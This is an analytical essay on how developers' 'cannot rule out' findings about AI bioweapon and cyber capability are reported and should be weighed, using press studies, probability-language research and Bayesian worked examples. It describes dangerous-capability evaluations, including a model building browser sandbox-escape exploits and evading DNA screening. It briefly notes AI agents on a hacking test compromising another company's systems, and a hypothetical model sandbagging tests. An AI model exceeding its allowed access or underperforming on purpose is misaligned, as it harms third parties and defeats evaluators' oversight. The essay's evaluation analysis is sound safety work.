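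One small website did change the meaning. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) put the caveat under a heading about "The Models They Couldn't Release", although the companies did release the models. It quoted the caveat correctly but introduced it as a serious problem that testing had "revealed", and three sentences later it said the report makes clear "that the capability exists".

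The mistake may have come from conflating two statements in the report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states without qualification that AI systems can provide detailed information relevant to developing biological and chemical weapons. It also states that developers could not rule out that this information is enough to help a novice make a weapon. A reader who sees "the capability" right after the quoted caveat will probably take it to mean the ability to help a novice make a weapon.

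*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025 by experts whom the state's governor had asked for advice, is a harder case. According to the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the report says the evidence that models contribute to weapons risks for novices "has grown" since the March draft. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that it also cites developers' accounts of "capability jumps".

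"Contribute to risks" is stronger than "cannot rule out" and could lead a legislator to think that somebody had shown the model has the dangerous ability. But it isn't clearly a misreading, because evidence can grow without settling the question, and a model that might have a dangerous ability does add to the risk. A news summary quoted in Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms* was more precise, describing AI as "on the cusp of letting novices create biological threats". OpenAI had used "on the cusp" for its own models.

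None of these documents for governments clearly presents a failure to rule out a capability as a finding that the model has it. But specialists drafted them and had room for qualifications, so they are a poor guide to what legislators say in hearings or write into the findings of a bill.

An official who makes a strong claim may be repeating another source rather than misreading a system card. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from their own examples that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons. An official who repeats this is relying on RAND's argument, which may be right or wrong. Survey results can also be misreported. Bettelheim and Owens reported a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought that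 AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon *or* will do so within two to three years. Citing the 70% as a view about today's models misstates the result, because it may include experts who expect the increase only in the future.

### How people understand "can" and "possible"

Journalists make some of these changes because they are rushed or want a good headline. But experiments on everyday words for probability suggest that readers would overestimate the danger even if journalists copied the hedges exactly.

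Much of this work comes from the Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen. *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025), a lecture looking back on that research, describes a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. Teigen asked students to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win...", and 80% of them wrote $1,000. They also wrote $1,000 when asked what it was "almost impossible" to win.

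People use "possible" for the most extreme outcome, however unlikely it is. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) tested this with 50 people online. They showed participants charts of, for example, how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, with most near the middle. Depending on the product, 73% to 77% of participants completed "it is possible that..." with the highest value. In earlier studies with similar charts, the values people chose had occurred in only 5% to 10% of cases.

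Listeners understand the word "possible" differently. Before the experiment, Juanchich and colleagues asked 43 Norwegian students what probability speakers have in mind when they say it is possible that a battery will last three hours, and the average answer was 53%.

The same gap exists for "can". Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found in several experiments that people use "can" for the highest values in a range, but readers of such statements take the outcome to be probable. They called this a communication paradox. Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found the same paradox in five experiments on climate forecasts, in Norwegian and English, with "could" and "may" as well as "can". This matters for system cards because developers and careful journalists hedge with "could" and "may".

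Later work has qualified part of the finding. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen found that people don't always prefer the extreme outcome. But people still overestimated how likely the predicted outcomes were, which matters more to someone reading a warning.

A developer's statement about weapons has the same structure as the battery example. A model's help to a novice could range from explaining a textbook to guiding the person through every step, and the developer names the most extensive help because that is where the threshold is set. If readers interpret "could help a novice create severe biological harm" as they interpret "it is possible that the battery will last three hours", they will put the chance at around half, though the developer may have had 5% or 60% in mind. But bioweapons are very different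 from batteries, and readers may discount or inflate a frightening claim for reasons that these experiments did not test.

They did not test "cannot rule out" either. In 2016 Alan Barnes, who has written about the language of intelligence reports, listed "it cannot be ruled out" among phrases too vague to be useful. When researchers asked people what probability they attach to a related phrase, "not certain", the answers have ranged from 5% to 70%.

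Even when a phrase conveys only a vague probability, it can point clearly in one direction. Teigen calls this directionality, and tests for it by asking people to continue a sentence after the word "because". People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because..." with reasons for a rise, and "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because..." with reasons against one.

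In an early experiment, Teigen described two forecasters. One said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right, and two-thirds chose the one who said "possible". Whether the phrase pointed toward the event or away from it mattered more to them than the probability behind it.

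A phrase's direction also affects decisions. Teigen found that people favour trying a treatment with "some possibility" of helping, but are reluctant if its benefit is "uncertain". In one version, about a patient with migraine, people took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%, but nearly everyone recommended the treatment after reading the first and only a third did after reading the second.

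Developers have used phrases that suggest opposite conclusions to describe what may be the same state of evidence. "We cannot rule out that the model could help a novice" leads readers to expect reasons why it could, such as its scores on virology questions. "We do not have definitive evidence that the model could help a novice" leads them to expect reasons for doubt, such as the mistakes that experts found. OpenAI used the second phrase for ChatGPT agent and both for GPT-5.3-Codex. A journalist who quotes only one of the phrases also repeats its slant.

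### Exaggeration in press releases and news

Medical news offers a way to check how often journalists add the exaggeration themselves. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (BMJ, 2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the research papers behind them, and 668 resulting news stories. They coded each release and story for claims that went further than the paper did.

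Sumner and colleagues rated claims about causes on a seven-point scale. Near the top, "might increase cancer risk" ranked below "can increase cancer risk", which ranked below "increases cancer risk". The ChatGPT agent stories would fall on similar steps, with Semafor's "might raise" lowest, then Fortune's "can provide", then "raises" in Semafor's headline. The researchers scored a news story's main claim by the strongest statement in its title and first two sentences, and separately recorded caveats from anywhere in the text. Under those rules, Fortune's sixth paragraph would count as a caveat but would not change the rating of its headline.

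The table shows how often news stories exaggerated, depending on whether the press release already did.

| Type of claim | Press releases that exaggerated | News exaggerated, if the press release did | News exaggerated, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

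Most of the exaggeration that Sumner and colleagues found in the news was already in the universities' press releases. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may independently exaggerate some of the same findings.

Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage either. Of those that made an exaggerated causal claim, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of those that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Caveats did not appear to put journalists off. Press releases with a caveat about a causal claim were covered more often, 69% compared with 51%, but there were few of them and this difference could also be due to chance.

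The coverage of ChatGPT agent fits this pattern only in part. The system card, which corresponds roughly to the research paper, included the caveat. The staff posts, which correspond to the press release, included both the caveat and the phrase "very real". Fortune had both sources and still wrote a headline stronger than either, so its story is closer to the 10% to 18% of stories in which journalists went further than a careful press release.

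The results give developers a reason to take care with launch posts as well as system cards. Universities may have written more careful press releases after the BMJ study drew attention to the problem. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the share of press releases that overstated causes fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. Chance or other changes might explain some of the drop, and the corresponding fall in exaggerated news was not statistically significant.

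### The reassuring misreading

Readers can also take too much comfort from the caveat. They can easily shorten "we do not have definitive evidence" to "there is no evidence", and the negative wording encourages this. Teigen notes a similar problem in climate science, where people tend to disregard an outcome that a scientist calls unlikely, even if it is serious enough to plan for.

Even careful writers can make a small version of this mistake. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, Teran correctly explained that OpenAI saw a risk that the model could help novices and was taking a precautionary approach. Teran later praised the company for acting "even without definitive evidence of risk". OpenAI lacked definitive evidence of the *capability*, but it had evidence of a serious chance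 that the model had the capability, and that chance is already a risk.

Some of that evidence came from SecureBio, an outside group, which gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. It also partly succeeded at a computer-based task about obtaining a pathogen, getting past an error that usually stopped earlier models. But it failed SecureBio's 15 hard virology questions, as o3 usually had, and a separate group of experts found no significant help with designing novel threats. OpenAI reported all of this in the card. These mixed results leave real doubt about the threshold, but they are very different from finding nothing.

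A more sophisticated reassurance is that the model was nothing new. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a specialist's review of the card, noted that the agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. That is a fair criticism of any report that presented the agent as a sudden leap, but it is reassuring only if o3 was safely below the threshold. OpenAI had described its earlier models as already on the cusp of that threshold. If the two models were about equally capable, the doubt about the agent also applies to o3.

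Others dismiss such warnings as marketing. A company that says its product might be dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and both OpenAI and Anthropic made their announcements while launching products in a competitive market. Perrigo pointed out that Anthropic's safety policy is voluntary, that the company judges its own compliance, and that Claude was bringing in over $2 billion in annualized revenue.

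Companies also have a commercial reason to understate what their models can do, because safeguards can put off paying customers. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic did not want its measures to affect customers. A company that wanted to look powerful could have left out the caveat, and one that wanted to avoid the cost of safeguards could have reported that its model was safely below the threshold. An outsider can't tell from the incentives alone whether a particular result is overstated or understated.

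People who dismiss the warning as marketing often make the same mistake as people who are alarmed by it. Both think the company said its model can help someone build a weapon, when it said only that its tests had not ruled this out. A sceptic can challenge that claim by asking whether the tests were too easy or whether any novices took part, and can give more weight to outside testers such as SecureBio than to the company's own staff.

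## What a failed rule-out says about capability

How much a failed rule-out should worry anyone depends largely on a number that developers don't publish: how often the same tests would fail to clear a harmless model. If testers can clear almost every harmless model, their failure to clear this one is a bad sign. If they can hardly ever clear one, the failure tells readers almost nothing. ("Harmless" here means only that a model is below the capability threshold. It may be dangerous in other ways.)

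### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after seeing new evidence. Let C stand for "the model has the capability" and F for "the tests ended in a failed rule-out". The probability that both are true equals the probability of C times the probability of F given C. It also equals the probability of F times the probability of C given F. Setting the two products equal and dividing by the probability of F gives:

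P(C | F) = P(F | C) × P(C) / [P(F | C) × P(C) + P(F | not C) × P(not C)]

The vertical bar means "given", and the terms are as follows.

- P(C) is the prior, the probability of the capability before anyone saw the test results. A forecaster might base it on the previous model's record and on what experts think. It has to leave out the new scores, or they would count twice.
- P(not C) is the probability that the model lacks the capability, which is 1 minus the prior.
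- P(F | C) is the chance of a failed rule-out if the model has the capability.
- P(F | not C) is the chance of a failed rule-out if the model lacks it.
- P(C | F) is the posterior, the probability of the capability after a failed rule-out. This is the number that readers want.

Suppose the prior probability that a model has a dangerous capability is 20%, and testers fail to rule the capability out for 98% of models that have it and 50% of models that don't. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real model. Out of 1,000 models, 200 have the capability, and testers fail to rule it out for 196 of them. They also fail to rule it out for 400 of the 800 models without it. A failed rule-out therefore raises the probability that a model has the capability from 20% to 196 in 596, or about 33%. Testers clear the other 404 models, of which 4, or about 1%, have the capability.

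So a clearance nearly rules out the capability, while a failed rule-out raises its probability only from one in five to one in three. A dangerous model would produce a failed rule-out 98% of the time, and a reader may conclude from this that a model with that result is 98% likely to be dangerous, which confuses P(F | C) with P(C | F).

### Likelihood ratios and saturated tests

The arithmetic is quicker in odds. *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (2021), a paper on the statistics of security research, gives Bayes' rule in this form: the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a test result is if the capability is present than if it is absent. In the example it is 98% divided by 50%, or 1.96. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which become 1.96 to 4, or 33% again.

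If testers fail to rule out the capability in half of harmless models, that result can be at most twice as likely for a dangerous model (a likelihood ratio of 2), even if the test catches every dangerous one. For a failed rule-out to be stronger evidence than that, testers have to clear more of the harmless models.

The table keeps the 98% fixed and varies the other two inputs.

| Chance of a failed rule-out if the model is harmless | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 5% prior | From a 20% prior | From a 50% prior | After a clearance, from a 20% prior |
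|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8 | 34% | 71% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.96 | 9% | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| 95% | 1.03 | 5% | 21% | 51% | 9% |

The bottom row is a saturated test, on which nearly every new model does well whether or not it is dangerous. A failed rule-out on such a test raises the probability only from 20% to about 21%. In the top row, the same "cannot rule out" finding would justify a probability of about 71%.

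Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about attempts to get harmful output from a model. If an attack method works 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models, the result doesn't help testers tell which kind they have. Readers can't notice this if the developer reports only the success rate.

The security paper also runs the calculation backwards, in what it calls a "reverse Bayesian argument", which starts from a conclusion and finds the prior needed to reach it. Suppose a reader sees "cannot rule out" and concludes that the model probably has the capability. If harmless models have a 50% chance of a failed rule-out, that reader must already have thought the capability at least 34% likely. With a saturated test the figure is 49%, so the result would barely change the reader's belief.

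Some rule-outs fail for reasons unrelated to high scores. If the testers ran out of time or didn't trust their elicitation, they probably would have failed to rule out the capability whether the model was dangerous or harmless. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the failed rule-out gives the reader little reason to change their prior.

### The D-dimer blood test

Doctors have used a test that is lopsided in this way for decades. It measures D-dimer, a fragment that the body produces when it breaks down a blood clot. Emergency departments use it for patients who may have a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung. *D-dimer Testing in Pulmonary Embolism with a Focus on Potential Pitfalls* (Wauthier, Favresse and colleagues, 2022) explains that almost all such clots raise the D-dimer level, but so do infection, pregnancy, injury, cancer and older age.

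A missed embolism can kill, so the test's designers are concerned first with missing very few. According to Wauthier and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that at least 95% of patients with a clot test positive (the test's sensitivity) and that at least 97% of patients who test negative be free of clots. Both thresholds are meant to limit missed clots, and this leads to more false alarms.

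The review *Novel Biomarkers Associated with Deep Venous Thrombosis* cites a study of 171 patients with a suspected embolism, in which the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 39%. Specificity is the share of patients without a clot who test negative, so 61% of those patients got a positive result. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 98 divided by 61, or 1.6. If a patient's chance of an embolism was 20% before the test, a positive result raises it to 29% and a negative one lowers it to about 1%. These figures are close to those in the invented example.

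Doctors interpret the results accordingly. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Diagnosis of Venous Thromboembolism* (2019), a guideline written by hematologists, does not allow an embolism to be diagnosed from a D-dimer blood test alone. A positive result leads to a scan. If the patient's chance of an embolism is already 50% or more, the guideline advises going straight to the scan because the blood test would add too little information.

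The test can also saturate. D-dimer levels rise with age, and *Raising the D-dimer bar* (Fatah, Catella and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of 13 patient groups in which specificity fell from 66.8% in people under 50 to 14.7% in people over 80. Similarly, as AI models improve at biology in general, their scores rise on tests that are supposed to indicate danger, and a pass mark that once separated models no longer does.

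Yıldırım, Bektaş and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Near‐Threshold Age‐Adjusted D‐Dimer*, provide an extreme case from a Turkish hospital. Of 979 patients aged 50 or over, 16.5% had an embolism. Among those who tested positive, the figure was 17.0%. The test caught all but one of the 162 clots, but it was also positive for 784 of the 817 patients without one. (Doctors had ordered a scan for everyone in the study, which probably left out many people whose negative result had spared them one, so the test would look better in ordinary use.)

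When Yıldırım and colleagues applied a higher cutoff for older patients, false alarms fell from 784 to 721, but missed clots rose from one to four. Larger studies have been more encouraging, and Fatah and colleagues conclude that adjusting the cutoff for age spares many older patients a scan without a meaningful loss of safety.

Medical researchers can make such adjustments because they eventually find out who had a clot, from a scan or from following patients for three months. AI developers cannot count how often their tests were wrong, because nobody has a collection of past models, each known to be above or below the threshold. They therefore have to use judgement to estimate both conditional probabilities in Bayes' rule.

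Developers could at least publish that judgement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard, would have developers state which scores count as evidence for or against a capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In its model answer, a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, is "strong evidence" that the capability is absent. A score above 60% is only "minor evidence" that it is present and calls for further testing. If developers wrote this beside each result, readers would know roughly which row of the table applies.

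### The weapons-planning trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 show how hard it is to choose those numbers for a real model. The trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a bioweapon came closest to a direct measurement. Anthropic compared the model with the internet because that is the easiest alternative for an attacker to reach. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, compared seven AI companies in 2025 and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

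Each group had 8 to 10 participants, supplied by two contracting firms. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported an average score of 25% for the group with only the internet, 42% for the group that also had Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group that had Claude Opus 4. It expressed uplift as the ratio of each Claude group's average to the internet-only group's, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. An earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Deloitte re-graded with its updated rubric, gave a ratio of 1.53.

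Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable, and thought that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic wrote that the result was close enough that it was "unable to rule out ASL-3".

That was a sensible reading of a small trial, because each average came with a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points. If the internet group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same performance with Opus 4 would have been an uplift of nearly 2.9, above the threshold. But every participant's plan contained critical failures, and Anthropic describes written plans as a much weaker proxy for the real world, where an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

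Unless participants could score above 100%, the trial could not have put a model in the range of significant risk. It could only have ruled that risk out or left it uncertain. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, points out that five times the internet group's 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have had an uplift above 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also have been out of reach under either definition that Ho and Berg consider.

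Still, the trial wasn't saturated. It separated Opus 4 from two other Claude models, both of which Anthropic placed below the threshold (though the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably less capable). A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 seems a fair guess for a result like this. It would raise a 20% probability that the model has the capability to between 33% and 43%, which is a good reason to take precautions but not enough to say that the model has the capability.

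Ho and Berg reached a similar conclusion about the evidence as a whole. They found that biology benchmarks, sets of questions a computer can grade, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They argue that low scores on these benchmarks are reassuring but high scores are "highly ambiguous". They could say little about the other tests because developers publish so few details. Anthropic, for example, had not explained where its 2.8 and 5 came from or what the graders' rubric contained.

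Ho and Berg also thought the tests left the sceptics' main arguments largely unanswered. A written exercise can't measure the physical skill that people gain only by doing experiments, and it captures little of how hard it is to get into a well-equipped laboratory unnoticed. They were unsure how much weight these objections deserve. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in turning on its stricter safeguards. The two conclusions are compatible because weak evidence in either direction leaves a serious possibility open.

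### Why overlapping tests don't add up

Anthropic ran other tests of Opus 4 against the same threshold. The table shows the main ones, with the marks the company set for itself.

| Test | Who built, ran or graded it | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Deloitte | 2.8 or less is acceptable | 2.53 |
| Three days of probing by biosecurity specialists | Deloitte | No fixed mark | More risk in some steps, but critical errors |
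| Long virology task 1 | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | SecureBio | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like Sonnet 3.7 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Deloitte | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
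| Evading the screening of DNA orders | SecureBio | A workable design that gets past several screening methods | Not reached |

You can multiply the likelihood ratios of several failed rule-outs only if, once you know whether the model has the capability, one result wouldn't help you predict the others. If five tests met this condition and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.96, five failed rule-outs would raise the probability that the model has the capability from 20% to 88%.

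These tests are far from independent. Deloitte helped with five of the seven and SecureBio with four, so the same people's ideas about what matters in building a weapon shaped many of them. All seven also measure what a model can do in text or on a computer. A model that could never guide a novice through laboratory work would still tend to do well on most of them if it had excellent book knowledge.

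The weight given to a second failed rule-out should depend on how likely it was, given the first. Suppose that a harmless model that has already done well on one virology test has a 90% chance of doing well on the next, and that a dangerous one has a 98% chance. Doing well on the second test then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09, and raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 33% to 35%. If the tests overlap completely, adding more of them leaves that probability at 33%.

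More testing can make the overall verdict less informative. A developer might clear a model only if each of five independent tests rules out a dangerous capability. If each test had a 50% chance of failing to rule it out in a harmless model, about 97% of harmless models would not be cleared, so the failure to clear a model would be little evidence that it was dangerous. Anthropic didn't apply such a strict rule. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the two long virology tasks, where ruling the capability out required a score below 50%, and the company cleared it on the rest of the evidence. But Anthropic also compiles the highest scores from any version it tested, which makes sense for a company that wants to miss nothing but produces more false alarms.

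The overlap affects reassuring results too. Kaur considers a model that recognizes a test and deliberately does badly. Every score then depends on the same decision, so ten low scores may provide no more information than one. Ordinary weak elicitation causes the same problem because it can lower a whole set of scores at once.

A reader who counts Opus 4's high scores as evidence that it has the capability must also count its weaker results as evidence against it. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of the 33 weapons questions, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic didn't consider the grading of that test very reliable. It also failed to produce a DNA design that both worked and escaped screening.

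### Greenblatt's 35%

Developers almost never attach a probability to "cannot rule out", and outsiders seldom do. One exception is Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who in 2025 estimated the chance that a well-elicited version of OpenAI's o3 was above the relevant threshold at perhaps 35%. He reasoned that o3 outscored expert virologists on SecureBio's test and that no transparent public test ruled the capability out.

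The 35% figure is close to the 33% in the worked example, but Greenblatt gave no prior or likelihood ratio, so it doesn't confirm the example's inputs. A prior of about 22% with a likelihood ratio of 1.96 gives roughly 35%, and so does a prior of about 5% with a likelihood ratio of 9.8. Greenblatt also stressed that the figure was one person's judgement, based partly on second-hand knowledge of the field.

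Giving a number makes clear the difference between a plausible capability and a likely one, which the usual wording blurs. Greenblatt called it quite plausible that o3 was above the threshold and said explicitly that this did not make it likely. At 35%, the model is more likely to lack the capability than to have it, but a cautious company would still want safeguards. Greenblatt thought developers should state their uncertainty in specific terms, ideally with numbers. A headline writer would find it much harder to turn "we think there is a 35% chance" into "has the ability".

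### When high scores justify a high probability

A failed rule-out is weak evidence of capability when harmless models often produce the same result, but it can be stronger evidence when the test is hard enough that few of them should. If nearly all capable models but only 10% of harmless ones would do as well, a 20% prior probability that the model has the capability rises to 71%, and a reader can correctly conclude that the model probably has it.

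The best candidate for such a test is the set of virology questions with images that SecureBio calls the Virology Capabilities Test. The questions cover problems that come up in real laboratory work, and their answers can't be found online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg are generally wary of benchmarks, but they thought that an AI beating the experts on this one made it especially more credible that AI could help an amateur.

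Anthropic considered the test saturated in May 2025, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%, by o3. Both had a point. A pass mark set at the experts' average no longer distinguished one new model from another, but scores still had room to rise. A reader can therefore learn more from how far a model scores above the mark than from the fact that it passed.

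Scores have risen since then. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest model answered about 61% of the questions correctly, nearly three times the experts' average. It did equally well on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass with shortcuts, and it scored far above the typical expert on SecureBio's other knowledge tests. A version of the model without safeguards scored 69.8% on a task about evading DNA screening. None of the Claude models of May 2025 could complete the whole job in that area.

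Developers also couldn't rule out the capability in several earlier models. For a new model that is better at biology than most of those, a prior of 20% is too low. With a prior of 50%, even the weak likelihood ratio of 1.96 gives a probability of 66%. But most of that figure comes from what people already knew about earlier models, rather than from the new failed rule-out.

How far to go beyond that depends on what stops a novice from making a weapon. If the main obstacle is knowledge, including how to troubleshoot a failed experiment, it is hard to see how a model could score 61% without being of significant help. Few harmless models would score that high, so the top row of the table applies. If the main obstacle is manual skill, a model could give better answers than any virologist and a beginner still couldn't do the lab work. Many harmless models would then get high scores, so a row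 nearer the bottom applies.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was uncertain about this. Most of the experts it surveyed considered hands-on and other unwritten knowledge important, while some thought that people overstate it as a barrier. Two readers who start at 20% and see the same 61% can therefore reasonably end up at 71% and 21%. More questions of the same type won't bring their estimates closer, but trials in which novices do the physical work might.

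## What would show that the capability is present

A developer can fairly write that a model "has the capability" once somebody has seen the model, or a person using it, do what the threshold describes. The next best evidence is success at a task so similar to the real one that a model below the threshold would almost certainly fail. Both results have a high likelihood ratio because models below the threshold rarely produce them.

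The evidence needed to show that a capability is present depends on the threshold. CB-1 is about people with basic training, so a demonstration needs such people, a laboratory, and a comparison group working without the model. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is about what a model can do on its own, so a demonstration needs only the model and something to attack.

Developers can seldom use their rule-out scores to show that a capability is present. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a biology test with 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that people rarely write down. The pass mark is 80%. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, but it also refused many, and OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. Counting refusals this way is right for a company that wants to avoid missing a dangerous ability,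 since the model may have known the answers, but the 90% score doesn't show that Astra knew them, because it includes questions Astra refused to answer.

Astra passed three of the four tests of this kind, and OpenAI thought two of the three might be saturated. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but added that laboratory studies of uplift might change that. OpenAI's evidence in cybersecurity was much stronger.

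### Astra's working exploits

In February 2026 OpenAI could not rule out High capability in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex. By August it had a stronger model, Astra, for which it could not rule out Critical. A model can meet that threshold in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many critical, hardened systems and build working attacks of every degree of severity, with no human stepping in. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. (Hardened systems have extra defences. An attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about is a zero-day exploit.)

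High benchmark scores could not settle the question, partly because Astra might have remembered the answers. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, along with the code that fixed them, and the model has to turn each flaw into an attack. Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then assembled 20 flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

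OpenAI's security experts also ran longer tests on real products. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, some standard research tools, web access, and a goal. Astra could split the work among up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but the rules barred them from offering ideas or steering the research.

Astra took 29 hours to develop an attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

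A model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended software has demonstrated the capability to do so. It can't succeed by luck or by recognising a question. The attack either runs or it doesn't, so a model without the skill would fail however generously the testers graded it.

It is less clear that the evidence meets the full definition of Critical. The definition requires "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's experts described two targets. Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, but OpenAI's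 experts had allowed it, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold is looser than the definition. It refers to "many well-protected systems" and to work "without a person guiding each step", but omits the requirements that the systems be critical and that no human intervene at all. A strict reader could accept that every exploit is real and still dispute whether the model meets the threshold. That dispute would be about how many systems count as "many", which is a much smaller doubt than whether the model can produce such exploits at all.

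OpenAI withheld the names of the products because some users may not have installed fixes, so outsiders can't yet check everything. It did report the flaws to the software's maintainers, so people outside the company can confirm that they are real.

### Why nobody can run the same test for a biological weapon

Testers can copy software, attack the copy on an isolated machine, see within hours or days whether the attack works, and wipe the machine afterwards. Even this carries some risk. AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test once compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But the isolation usually holds, and when an attack works, the software's makers learn about a flaw they can fix.

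The equivalent test for a biological weapon would be to make a pathogen and show that it causes mass casualties. Testers can't responsibly make the pathogen even if they never release it, because making it is most of the danger. This limits what they can learn even about designs on paper. Anthropic wrote of its June 2026 trials that it could not experimentally test the biological designs Claude Mythos 5 produced, and so could not directly assess whether they would work. It had to rely on experts' opinions of documents.

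Thresholds for novices are also difficult to test because one success proves very little. A single working exploit shows that a model can write one, but a novice who completes a laboratory procedure with a model might have completed it with a search engine. Uplift is the difference between groups with and without the model, and researchers need enough people in each group to distinguish it from chance.

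Evaluators can get partial evidence of the capability by testing with a harmless organism that requires similar skills. They then have to argue that the harmless task is about as hard as the dangerous one, and critics can object that it is easier or harder.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a very small trial that Anthropic ran in 2024. Eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. The company took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many experts believe, though a trial with eight people and easy protocols can provide only weak evidence.

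*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Its funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic had agreed to co-sponsor such a study, and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics.

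The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

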